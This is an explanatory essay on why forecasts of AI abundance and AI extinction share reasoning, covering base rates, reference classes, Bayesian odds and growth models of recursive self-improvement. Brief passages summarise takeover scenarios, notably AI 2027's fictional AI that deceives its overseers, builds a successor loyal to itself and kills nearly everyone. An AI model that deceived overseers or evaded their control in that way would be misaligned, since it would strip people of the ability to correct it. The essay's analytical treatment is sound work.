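# The Shared Reasoning Behind Predictions of AI Utopia and AI Catastrophe

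## Two extreme forecasts and the argument they have in common

Predictions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) range from a world in which machines produce everything people want to one in which machines have killed everyone. Some people conclude that societies should pursue AI or speed it up because it may bring an enormously good outcome, which is the upside argument. The downside argument is that societies should slow, restrict or stop AI because it may bring extinction or a permanent loss of human control. These arguments lead to opposite recommendations but share most of their steps. People who expect AI to change fairly little reject those shared steps.

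In June 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put all three views on one chart in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. The chart shows US output per person from 1870 to 2024, followed by several projections to 2050. Output per person grew steadily at about 1.9 percent a year, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer. Income doubles roughly every 37 years at that rate. One line continues the trend, which would leave Americans about 63 percent richer in 2050 than in 2024. A red line shows a benign "technological singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence, machines come to produce everything and scarcity ends. A purple line shows the malign version, which ends in human extinction.

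Wynne and Derr gave neither extreme much weight and found little empirical evidence for either, though they noted that scientists in the field take the extinction scenario seriously enough to call for guidelines. The line they thought more reasonable shows annual productivity growth rising by 0.3 percentage points for a decade. That is the low end of a range from economists at Goldman Sachs, which goes up to 3.0 points with a median of 1.5. If incomes rise as much as productivity, after ten years they would be about 3 percent above trend at the low end, about 16 percent at the median and about a third at the top. The moderate forecasts therefore differ by a factor of ten, and none comes near the red line.

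Believers in either extreme usually reply to a chart like this that AI is unlike anything in the historical period it shows. Wynne and Derr respond briefly that people thought electrification and computers were at least as important in their day. That is a fair reminder, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a steady record is good evidence about the future only if whatever produced it continues.

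### Five terms

Suppose a commuter's morning train ran late on 20 of the last 100 mornings. A *base rate* is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, here 20 percent. The commuter has to choose which cases are comparable. They could count every train on the line, only the 8:15, or only the 8:15 on icy mornings, and each count would give a different rate. The set of cases they choose is the *reference class*.

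A *tail outcome* is one far from the typical outcome, in either direction, such as a train arriving four hours late because it broke down in a tunnel. A *regime change* is a break after which past patterns no longer predict the future. If the railway company replaces its signals, for example, last year's delays are little help in predicting this year's.

*Expected value* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Let the train be on time with probability 0.80, ten minutes late with probability 0.19 and four hours late with probability 0.01. The expected delay in minutes is then

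(0.80 × 0) + (0.19 × 10) + (0.01 × 240) = 4.3.

The one bad morning in a hundred accounts for 2.4 of those 4.3 minutes, more than half. Anyone who decides by expected value will therefore think a lot about rare, extreme outcomes, and will care a great deal whether their true probability is 0.01 or 0.001.

### The argument in five steps

With the details removed, the argument common to both forecasts goes like this:

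1. AI will come to exceed human ability.
2. Past rates of change then stop applying.
3. The outcome is enormous.
4. Its probability is not negligible.
5. The prospect should therefore govern what people do now.

The second step is the claim that past patterns will no longer hold, which sets aside historical base rates. The rest of the argument is an expected-value calculation that includes an extreme, unlikely outcome. The larger that outcome, the smaller the probability needed to support the conclusion.

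Two arguments can share a form without being equally true. Two commuters may both expect next month's trains to depart from their past record, one because she watched engineers replace the signals and the other because he has a good feeling about it. Both claim a regime change, but only she has evidence for it. Similarly, the shared form of the arguments for utopia and catastrophe discredits neither, and evidence for a step in one may not support the corresponding step in the other.

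### The upside version

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) says humanity is "poised for an intelligence takeoff" in both machines and the people they assist. He wants to place intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity", until physical goods cost no more than pencils and the human population can pass 50 billion. He gives no probabilities. Many of his sentences open with "We believe", and he presents the good outcome as what will happen unless somebody obstructs it. He concludes that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder".

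Andreessen fits the five steps less neatly on past rates, because he does not claim a clean break with history. He writes that the upward spiral of markets and technology has run for hundreds of years, and he appeals to 300 years of experience to show that technology raises wages. He borrows the "Law of Accelerating Returns" from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the idea that technological advances raise the rate of further advance. In this account, the past is still a guide to the direction of change but no longer to its speed. Andreessen also says that he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse" and that change only happens on the margin, which is hard to reconcile with driving anything to infinity.

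Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is much more careful. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He assumes, without arguing for it, that such a system will arrive reasonably soon, and considers the five to ten years that follow.

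Amodei rejects the idea that AI would change the world in seconds or days, because cells grow at a fixed speed, experiments often depend on the results of earlier ones, data are scarce, and laws and habits slow change. In biology, the field he trained in, he thinks perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years after they first became possible, which suggests to him that a shortage of talent limits progress. He thinks powerful AI might raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold and so deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which he calls a "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year.

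Amodei assumes that many historical trends will continue, but faster. He describes a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 as "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century. This reasoning works only if the trend would have continued anyway. As he concedes, the earlier gains came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, and slowing ageing is a different problem. His cancer forecast has a similar but smaller problem. Death rates have fallen about 2 percent a year, which would cut them by some 87 percent over a century, but the 95 percent cut he thinks possible would take nearly 150 years at that pace. His forecast therefore requires discoveries that go beyond the historical trends, as well as faster progress.

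He gives no overall probability for the good outcome and warns that everything he predicts "could very easily be wrong". His advice is also more mixed than Andreessen's. He wants a coalition of democracies to scale AI quickly and keep a lead over authoritarian states, but he focuses on the risks because he sees them as the only obstacle to a "fundamentally positive future".

### The downside version

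Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They say they mean this literally.

People who predict utopia and people who predict catastrophe both expect developers to eventually build AI that surpasses humans. MIRI maintains that human-level ability is not a ceiling for AI. A review in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, gives two of the supporting reasons: companies could build AI that automates AI research, and nothing in physics keeps silicon minds forever inferior to biological ones. Aircraft and nuclear weapons also once seemed unattainable.

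*Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website, argues that the record of earlier technologies shouldn't reassure anyone about smarter-than-human AI. Its authors say they are keener than the average person on nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and new drugs, and less worried than most about nuclear war and worst-case climate change. They claim that only smarter-than-human AI will break from the pattern of earlier technologies, calling it "a special case" because other technologies "don't think for themselves, or plot ways to escape". Their views on other technologies rule out the suspicion that they are gloomy by temperament, but don't show that AI really is an exception.

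Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction rather than abundance because they think few of the possible futures are good. A prediction that exactly eight whales will exist in two hundred years, all of them purple, would be hopeless even though someone could imagine many ways for it to come true. Such a specific outcome won't happen unless something powerful steers towards it. They put a future in which superintelligent AI suits human beings in the same category. They write that researchers have very little ability to choose where AI systems steer, and that most of the many possible directions are not good.

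The whale argument depends almost entirely on the claim that researchers lack control. It is strong if training does not reliably push AI systems towards what people want. But if training does, a good future is like eight purple whales in a world where a competent breeder has set out to produce them, and the number of alternatives gives little reason to think it unlikely.

MIRI calls human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like present understanding and methods, so this version of the argument does not depend on a small probability. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an unsure reader who puts the odds at fifty-fifty has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. They want humanity to "hit the brakes" and believe this is possible.

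### One story with two endings

The two forecasts were linked early on. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, setting off an *intelligence explosion* in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His claim implies abundance, but the proviso allows for catastrophe if people cannot control the machine.

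*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, turns that sentence into a narrative. It follows one storyline until the autumn of 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, speeds up its research by using each generation of its AI to help build the next. China steals one of the models and follows close behind. Then OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, and an oversight committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

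The same acceleration leads to both endings. In one, the committee carries on with the AI system, which designs a successor loyal to itself, and by about 2030 the AIs have killed nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company shuts the system down and rebuilds with models whose reasoning people can read. It then develops a superintelligence that obeys its overseers, which creates enormous wealth and gives a small committee an uncomfortable amount of power.

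*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a similar split among experts. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain military and economic supremacy, while believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of the superintelligence. The two groups largely agree on how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether its operators will be able to control it. A third group, which holds the "replacement doctrine", expects AI to take over human tasks without upsetting the basic structure of the economy or geopolitics. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues work at ControlAI and Conjecture, which both warn about loss of control, and the dominance doctrine predicts supremacy for one state rather than abundance for everyone. Still, the first two groups disagree about the same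 condition that Good set in his proviso, that the machine can be kept under control.

Because the two forecasts share so much of their reasoning, many people hold both at once. The blogger Zvi recounts in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei followed his hopeful essay with one about the dangers. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reports that Amodei has described himself as "relatively an optimist" while giving a 25 percent chance that things go "really really badly". The same article recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Yudkowsky and Soares think the future will probably be wonderful if humanity avoids wiping itself out, and that with a lot more time people could put themselves in a good position to build superintelligence safely.

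In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, a September 2026 essay in *Prospect* magazine, Mudd writes of a clash between two "quite incompatible ways of imagining the end". One person can consistently assign some probability to both, even if the futures themselves may be incompatible. Someone who puts 25 percent on disaster has 75 percent left to divide among abundance, disappointment and everything in between.

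### Where the two camps part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points of disagreement about AI risk in nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is a long-form interview show with many guests from the technology industry. They first circulated the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, and a third model reconciled the results. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations (claims about what is desirable). When a guest left a premise unstated, the models filled it in, assuming that the guest meant to be coherent. About three quarters of the 1,943 conclusions needed at least one such addition.

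Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired each optimistic chain of reasoning with each pessimistic one and dropped the pairs in which both came from the same person. The models classified 82 percent of the remaining 9,182 pairs as outright contradictions, compared with 37 percent of the pairs about AI's effect on jobs. The models then searched the contradictory pairs for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers resolved the others. As a baseline, Koçak and colleagues assumed that each type of premise would cause disagreement in proportion to how often speakers used it.

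| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Existential risk: baseline | Jobs: share of root disagreements | Jobs: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. The two camps seldom disagree about what AI can do today, and they disagree about values less often than the baseline predicts. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist on the optimistic side, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled permanently, both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether anyone could recover from a failure. The main division in the existential-risk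 debate is between people who see AI as an artifact its makers can design and control and people who see it as a process whose abilities and failures exceed what humans can foresee. The argument about jobs is over regime change, meaning whether the old pattern, in which technology destroys some work and creates more, still holds.

These results deserve moderate confidence. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and had no reservations about 196, but they checked only the extraction. The main support for the later judgement of which premises contradict each other is that the models agreed. The guests of one podcast are also an unusual sample. However, a separate project supports the findings of Koçak and colleagues. In that project, opposing experts argued with one another for months, and their differences also came more from causal models and forecasts than from morals.

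However, the study's optimists are a different group from the believers in the upside argument. One of their main lines of reasoning, which the models found in ten chains from ten speakers, is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. A guest who believes this rejects both the takeoff Andreessen predicts and the extinction Yudkowsky and Soares predict, for the same reason. In this debate, "optimist" therefore includes people who expect AI to bring great benefits as well as those who expect it to change little.

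## Base rates and the choice of comparison class

People who make the upside argument set aside a record of steady growth. American income per person has risen by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, and world output has also grown fairly steadily in recent decades. In his 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article "Economics Of The Singularity", the economist Robin Hanson looked at estimates of world output from 1950 to 2003. Technology changed enormously in those years, but he found no short burst of growth that anyone could trace to a particular invention.

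Those who make the downside argument set aside a much longer record, the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. Taken at face value, the two records suggest that people in 2050 will be alive and moderately richer, which is what people who expect little from AI believe. Defenders of both arguments reply that these are the wrong cases to count, and they propose others.

### Growth revolutions and displaced species

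The best-developed rival comparison class for the upside consists of the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years after farming began. Since the industrial revolution, world output has doubled about every 15 years. Each transition therefore sped up growth by a factor of roughly 60 to 250. Hanson wrote that another such transition would have the economy doubling every week to every month. His own factors imply a slightly longer doubling time, between three weeks and three months, but either rate would make the 1.9 percent trend irrelevant.

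Two transitions are a very small sample. In LessWrong comments listed under *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz doubted that two could establish a law-like series. The forecaster Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume present growth will continue forever either, and any forecast of future transitions needs some model. The data are also weak. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson himself calls the evidence on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

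Even people who accept past economic transitions as the comparison class can reach different estimates, depending on how they count. Two transitions in roughly 10,000 years suggest about a 2 percent chance of another per century. Hanson also counted how many times the economy doubled in each era. It doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era, and ten times in the industrial era by 2008, so another transition looked overdue by that measure.

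For predictions of catastrophe, the rival comparison class is species displaced by a more capable species. The closest examples are humanity's own relatives. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall note in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) that the human lineage probably drove some other hominin species extinct, and that no other species of the genus *Homo* survives. Many other vertebrates have also disappeared, about 543 species since 1900 according to *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*. At the natural background rate, about six of the 29,400 species in that study would go extinct in a century.

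The extinction of 543 out of 29,400 vertebrate species is a terrible record, but it amounts to a loss of less than 2 percent if the displaced-species class includes every vertebrate that has lived alongside modern humans. If the class includes only other human species, the loss is 100 percent. Which figure is relevant depends on whether AI systems would compete with people for the same things, and we can't determine that by counting species.

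The two rival classes also overlap. Farming made farmers numerous, and they displaced the hunters, so the same event was a growth revolution for the farmers and a displacement for the hunters.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their blogs about how suddenly AI might take off, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). By Hanson's summary, both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent.

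Hanson relied on the growth transitions to farming and industry, which spread widely without any single farm or factory taking over the world. He thought this was mainly because competitors could learn from one another. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, who led a small team in the 1960s that built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Engelbart had a large head start with tools that improved one another, yet he displaced no competitors, and Hanson asked why a self-improving program should do better.

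Yudkowsky called the comparison with farming and industry "flabbergasting". The only event he would compare to self-improving AI was the origin of life. A molecule began to copy itself, with errors, and the descendants that copied themselves better spread. No similar process existed on Earth, and every living thing descends from that one start. His comparison would suggest that one winner takes everything, rather than that many people share the gains as they did with farming and industry.

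Yudkowsky argued that a new kind of cause can break every earlier trend, not that anyone could extrapolate from a single case. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before its first flight because they understand each part. People planning an ordinary project predict better by asking how similar projects turned out, since planners are usually too optimistic. But when the underlying causes change, he argued, past cases are no longer a guide, and people can draw only loose conclusions from the causes themselves. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. Human engineers produced that trend, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if minds a million times faster took over the engineering.

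They also disagreed about who should define the comparison class. Yudkowsky objected that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming the conclusion. Hanson answered that his categories came from growth economics, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades, while Yudkowsky had worked out his own. Neither could show that his preferred class had ever predicted a transition in advance. Yudkowsky couldn't think of a historical case in which the two methods had conflicted. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post *The Weak Inside View*, Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his own series would not continue.

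In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". One commenter had dismissed the intelligence explosion because it belonged with "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", whose success rate was allegedly 0 percent. Using that class rules out both utopia and catastrophe, leaving the view that AI will change little. But anyone who uses it has already decided that AI is more like a prophecy than like the steam engine.

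A comparison class deserves weight to the extent that its members share the cause that would produce the outcome. The growth transitions are fair evidence about how much an economy can speed up when something removes its main bottleneck, but poor evidence about whether machines would obey their owners. The fate of other hominins shows what can happen to the weaker of two competitors, but not whether people and AI would compete.

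### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

An event that has never happened has an observed frequency of zero, but zero is a rash estimate after a short record. Someone who has seen three sunrises shouldn't be certain of a fourth. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a remedy, the *rule of succession*. It treats every possible success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset and then updates on the record. After S successes in T trials, the probability of success on the next trial is

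(S + 1) / (T + 2).

Ten failures in a row give 1/12, or about 8 percent, and a hundred give 1/102, or about 1 percent. The estimate keeps falling but never reaches zero.

Laplace's rule needs a definition of a trial, and the historical record doesn't provide one. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33 percent chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 48 percent. Dividing the decade into shorter trials moves the answer towards 50 percent. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the length of a trial. After T years without the event, the probability of a further t years without it is 1 / (1 + t/T), so after ten years without an earthquake, the chance of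 another ten without one is 50 percent.

A deeper problem with Laplace's rule is its starting assumption. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Given that researchers had tried since 1956 and had not succeeded by the end of 2020, the rule gave a 20 percent chance that they would succeed by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the rule also implies that AI's founders had a 50 percent chance of success in their first year.

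He replaced that 50 percent with a figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, after considering other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build and technologies that had transformed work. His central estimate fell to 8 percent, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent. He deliberately left out evidence about how AI research was going. Much of that evidence has arrived since he wrote in 2021, so his 8 percent is a starting point, not a current forecast.

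Base rates are even less useful for predicting utopia or extinction, because nobody has yet lived alongside AI that surpasses people at everything. With no trials to count, Laplace's rule gives every outcome a probability of 1/2, which is just the rule's starting assumption. Utopia, extinction and a future in which little changes each get 1/2, and these probabilities can't all be right because at most one of the three can happen.

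### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Humans have survived natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for about 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this record to estimate an upper limit on the natural extinction rate. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If μ is 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−13.8), roughly one in a million. They concluded that the natural risk is almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000 per year.

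Accepting less certainty gives a tighter bound. At a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had about one chance in ten of lasting this long, so the true rate is probably lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the bound to 1 in 870,000 a year. Over a century, these two bounds are about 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. Both are consistent with the fossil record, in which the typical hominin species lasted several hundred thousand years.

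The calculation covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over that time. Surviving two hundred thousand years without nuclear weapons is no evidence about the risk they pose. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if just one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their loosest bound. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone across a wide range of environments and defeat people's attempts to respond. It adds that new technology is likely to make more devastating weapons possible and may cause accidental disasters.

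Believers in catastrophe can therefore set the survival record aside when the danger is a new technology. Believers in abundance can make a similar argument for setting aside 150 years of growth, because people did nearly all the research in that time. Both arguments answer an objection, but neither shows how likely the predicted outcome is. We can infer from the survival record that if humanity does die out this century, the cause will probably be man-made, but the record isn't evidence that humanity will die out.

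### Records that only survivors can read

Survival is also peculiar evidence because nobody could have recorded the alternative. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this *observer selection* makes the past look too safe. Suppose that in some period a giant eruption has a 50 percent chance of occurring and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Half of all possible histories contain no eruption, 5 percent contain an eruption with survivors, and 45 percent end with nobody left. Among the histories that still have people in them, only 5 in 55 include an eruption. The survivors would therefore put the risk at 9 percent when it was 50 percent, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. The paper concluded that nobody should have any confidence in historical estimates for events that no one would survive.

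Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that a long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare, and that this cancels the bias. He imagines a man who tosses a coin many times to learn how often it lands heads. The man's dog sometimes barks at heads, but this time it stays silent. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Similarly, once geologists have counted the eruptions in a long record, knowing that none was fatal should not change their estimate of how often eruptions happen. A historian on Mars, who would have survived humanity's extinction, should draw the same conclusion from the same record.

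Thomas has the stronger argument, because people should reason from the evidence they have, which includes humanity's long survival. But the dispute makes little difference to the bound on natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for observer selection, and in their simplest model the correction moved the loosest bound only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The bias became severe only when they assumed that intelligent observers almost never appear early, which they considered implausible.

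A list of past extinction forecasts can contain only failures, because no one would be left to read the list if one had come true. Utopian forecasts don't have this problem, since people would be around to notice whether a promised age of abundance had arrived. A list of past utopian forecasts could therefore contain successes as well as failures.

Even if Thomas is right and survival counts fully as evidence, the two cases still differ because nobody can study a series of correct extinction forecasts to find out what a well-founded one looks like. People who warn of extinction have to argue from near misses, smaller disasters and the fate of other species, while people who promise abundance can point to past booms.

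### How much evidence a low base rate demands

Someone can start from a low base rate and still reach a high probability, but the lower the base rate, the stronger the evidence they need. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the outcome is coming than if it isn't.

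Suppose someone starts at 1 in 1,000, which is close to the 1 in 870 bound on natural extinction over a century. The odds are 1 to 999. A probability of 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9. The evidence needed to move from one to the other is

(1/9) ÷ (1/999) = 111.

To raise a forecast from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a forecaster needs evidence that is 111 times more probable if the outcome is coming than if it isn't. Seven independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if the outcome is coming, would be enough, because 2⁷ is 128. The arithmetic is the same for utopia and extinction. A forecaster who starts from a class with a rate of 1 in 100 needs a ratio of only 11, so the choice of class can change the required strength of evidence tenfold.

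Impressive evidence can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose an AI system passes a difficult professional exam. That result would be likely whether the world is heading for abundance, extinction, or decades of slow adoption by businesses, so it should hardly change anyone's forecast. Proof that AI systems can run whole research programmes without people would favour both extremes over the view that little will change. To tell abundance from extinction, people need evidence about whether developers can control such systems.

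### Are the probabilities fit for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that no one can estimate the chance of extinction from AI well enough to guide policy. It says a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by induction, deduction or subjective judgement, and it rejects all three for this question.

Induction means counting similar cases. It works for car insurers, whose estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which past accidents they use. It can work tolerably well for political events that look unique. No country had ever left the euro, for example, but forecasters could compare a Greek exit with other withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and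 Kapoor say that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deduction requires a reliable theory, which researchers have for asteroid impacts. They can count thousands of small impacts, extrapolate to large ones, and use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, some forecasters have assumed that a machine would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption far weaker than the theory of asteroid impacts, and it doesn't address the question of control.

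Forecasters must then rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. Superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, gave a median of 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller. Participants debated for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

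Track records can't show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never reports a figure below 1 percent. She would overstate every one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, yet under one standard scoring method it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a perfect forecaster. They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development on the basis of such risk estimates, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons it can explain. They favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

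Nearly all of this applies to utopia as well. No society has gone through a machine-made end to scarcity, so there are no past cases to count. Economic theory provides a little more basis for deducing the chance of utopia, but the answer depends on how much human work AI can take over, which the theory has to assume. As for judgement, Andreessen and Amodei give no overall probability, so there is no spread of estimates to criticise. A forecaster who gave every one-in-a-million windfall a 1 percent chance would also go undetected for a hundred million forecasts.

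Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because restrictions impose costs. By the same principle, people who cite coming abundance to argue for public money for AI or exemptions from safety rules should also have to justify their probabilities, because the public would bear the costs.

One good reply to the essay was that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restricting AI is "likely to increase x-risk", as they say it is, and a policy that suits a range of estimates should also work if the risk is high. Another good reply asked what forecasters assume people will do about the risk when they give a probability of doom. Astronomers can calculate the asteroid risk as if nobody intervened, but AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what people want is part of making a product that sells. The same objection applies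 to any single probability of utopia.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends stating probabilities because they show over time who predicts AI progress accurately, and because they complement scenario planning. This argument is persuasive for milestones such as test results or effects on jobs, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting. It is much weaker for extinction, because nobody could ever score a correct prediction of it.

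The most important reply is that governments act on a probability even when they decline to state one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.2 percent. A government that weighs expected costs and rejects the rule is acting as if the chance were lower. The same reasoning applies to a subsidy meant to bring abundance closer. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments must weigh legitimacy as well as expected costs, and a government that does so reveals less about the odds it accepts.

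The threshold also shows when the disagreement between forecasters matters. Someone who puts the chance of this disaster at 0.38 percent and someone who puts it at 3 percent should both accept the $1 billion rule. If the rule cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 2 percent, and only the second person should accept it.

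## The claim that AI breaks with past trends

Predictions that depart from the historical record need a justification, and people who expect abundance and people who expect extinction give the same one. Human researchers have so far done the work of improving AI, and it takes decades to raise and train more of them. If AI systems can do that work, each generation can speed up the development of the next. I. J. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and people in the field now often call it *recursive self-improvement*. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that in some economic models, years of progress happen within months once AI does the research.

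Such a cycle doesn't have to keep accelerating. A company that reinvests its profits also feeds its output back into its own growth, but most companies don't grow to dominate the economy. The outcome depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the capability of AI systems, and suppose it grows according to

dA/dt = cA^(1+e).

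The left side is the rate at which A increases. The constant c sets the overall pace, and e sets how strongly existing capability affects further growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^e, which rises if e is positive, stays level if e is zero and falls if e is negative.

When e is above zero, the growth rate rises along with A. Starting from a level A0, the solution is

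A(t) = (A0^(−e) − c·e·t)^(−1/e).

When e is above zero, the expression in brackets shrinks to zero at time 1/(c·e·A0^e), and A becomes infinite at that time. Mathematicians call this *hyperbolic* growth. When e is zero, the growth rate stays at c, so A grows exponentially, like a bank balance at compound interest, and never reaches infinity. When e is below zero, A keeps growing but its growth rate keeps falling.

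In the table, A starts at 1 and c is 0.693, so A would double every year if its initial growth rate never changed.

| e | A after 2 years | A after 10 years | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.6 | – | 2.9 years |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | about 135,000 | 14.4 years |
| 0 | 4 | 1,024 | never |
| −0.5 | 2.9 | 20 | never |

Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. If e is 0.5, the first doubling takes ten months, the second seven and the third five, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2.9 years.

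No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before the date when it gives an infinite answer, as electricity, chips or something else runs short. People who predict an explosion need only claim that many fast doublings happen before then. A burst of progress could even occur without a positive e. If automation multiplied c by ten with e at −0.5, AI would make ten years of progress in the first year and then continue to slow down.

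### What e stands for and how large it is

The value of e depends on two opposing effects. More capable AI adds research effort, because companies can run many copies of it and each copy does better work. But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Researchers often compare the two effects using r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles. If effort grows in step with A, and twice the effort gives twice the pace, then e = 1 − 1/r, which is positive when r is above 1.

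In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated r for kinds of software where they could measure both effort and progress. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records, r was about 0.8. This makes e −0.25, so each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the last. The central estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1, with wide margins of error.

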